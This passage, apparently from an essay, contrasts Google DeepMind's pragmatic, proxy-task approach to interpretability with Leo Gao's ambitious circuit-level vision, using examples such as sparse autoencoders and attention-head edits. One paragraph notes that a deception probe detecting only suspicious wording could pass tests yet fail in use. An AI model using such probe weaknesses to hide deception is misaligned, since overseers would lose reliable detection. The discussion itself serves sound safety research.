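Some researchers think the field should worry less about proving mechanisms and more about whether its methods help with real problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team has taken this direction. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, objective tasks that stand in for a larger goal such as making advanced AI safe. It considers a proxy good if success on it would convince you that you had made progress towards that goal. This criterion is about likelihood ratios, though the team doesn't put it that way.

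The team's main example is its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team first judged the autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with few active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew whether better scores meant the features were more useful or correct. The team learned more from testing specific predictions. For instance, it expected probes built on a few of these features to work better than other probes on unfamiliar kinds of data, but they mostly didn't.

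Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task matters only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. For example, a deception probe that detects only suspicious wording might pass every test and still fail in use. So researchers who want to know when a method will stop working still need to ask why it works.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that future AI systems will probably differ greatly from today's, and that a fix nobody understands could fail without warning. He compares relying on such fixes to repairing software by changing settings at random until the problem goes away. He also argues that ambitious research can measure its progress, because researchers can replace every part of a model outside a proposed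 circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest such tests he can think of, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

Gao's group trains models with very few connections. He says the group can explain behaviours about as complex as the IOI task with half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas the IOI circuit has 26 heads of 64 channels each. He concedes that the comparison is not quite fair, because his group built new models that are easier to interpret. One commenter doubts that anyone could fully understand a large model, because a person can't hold all its detail in mind and hidden structure anywhere could invalidate an explanation. The commenter adds that self-repair and negative heads make even an approximate explanation difficult.

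The two camps need different evidence because they make different claims. If the developer of the code-writing model wants fewer mismatched quotation marks, she only needs to show that adjusting head 6.2 reduces them on realistic code and works better than simpler remedies, such as a better prompt. She doesn't need to know what the head does. A successful adjustment is only weak evidence that she has found the mechanism, just as successful edits to GPT-J revealed little about where the model stored a fact. To predict whether the adjustment will work in the next version of the model, she needs to know why it worked.
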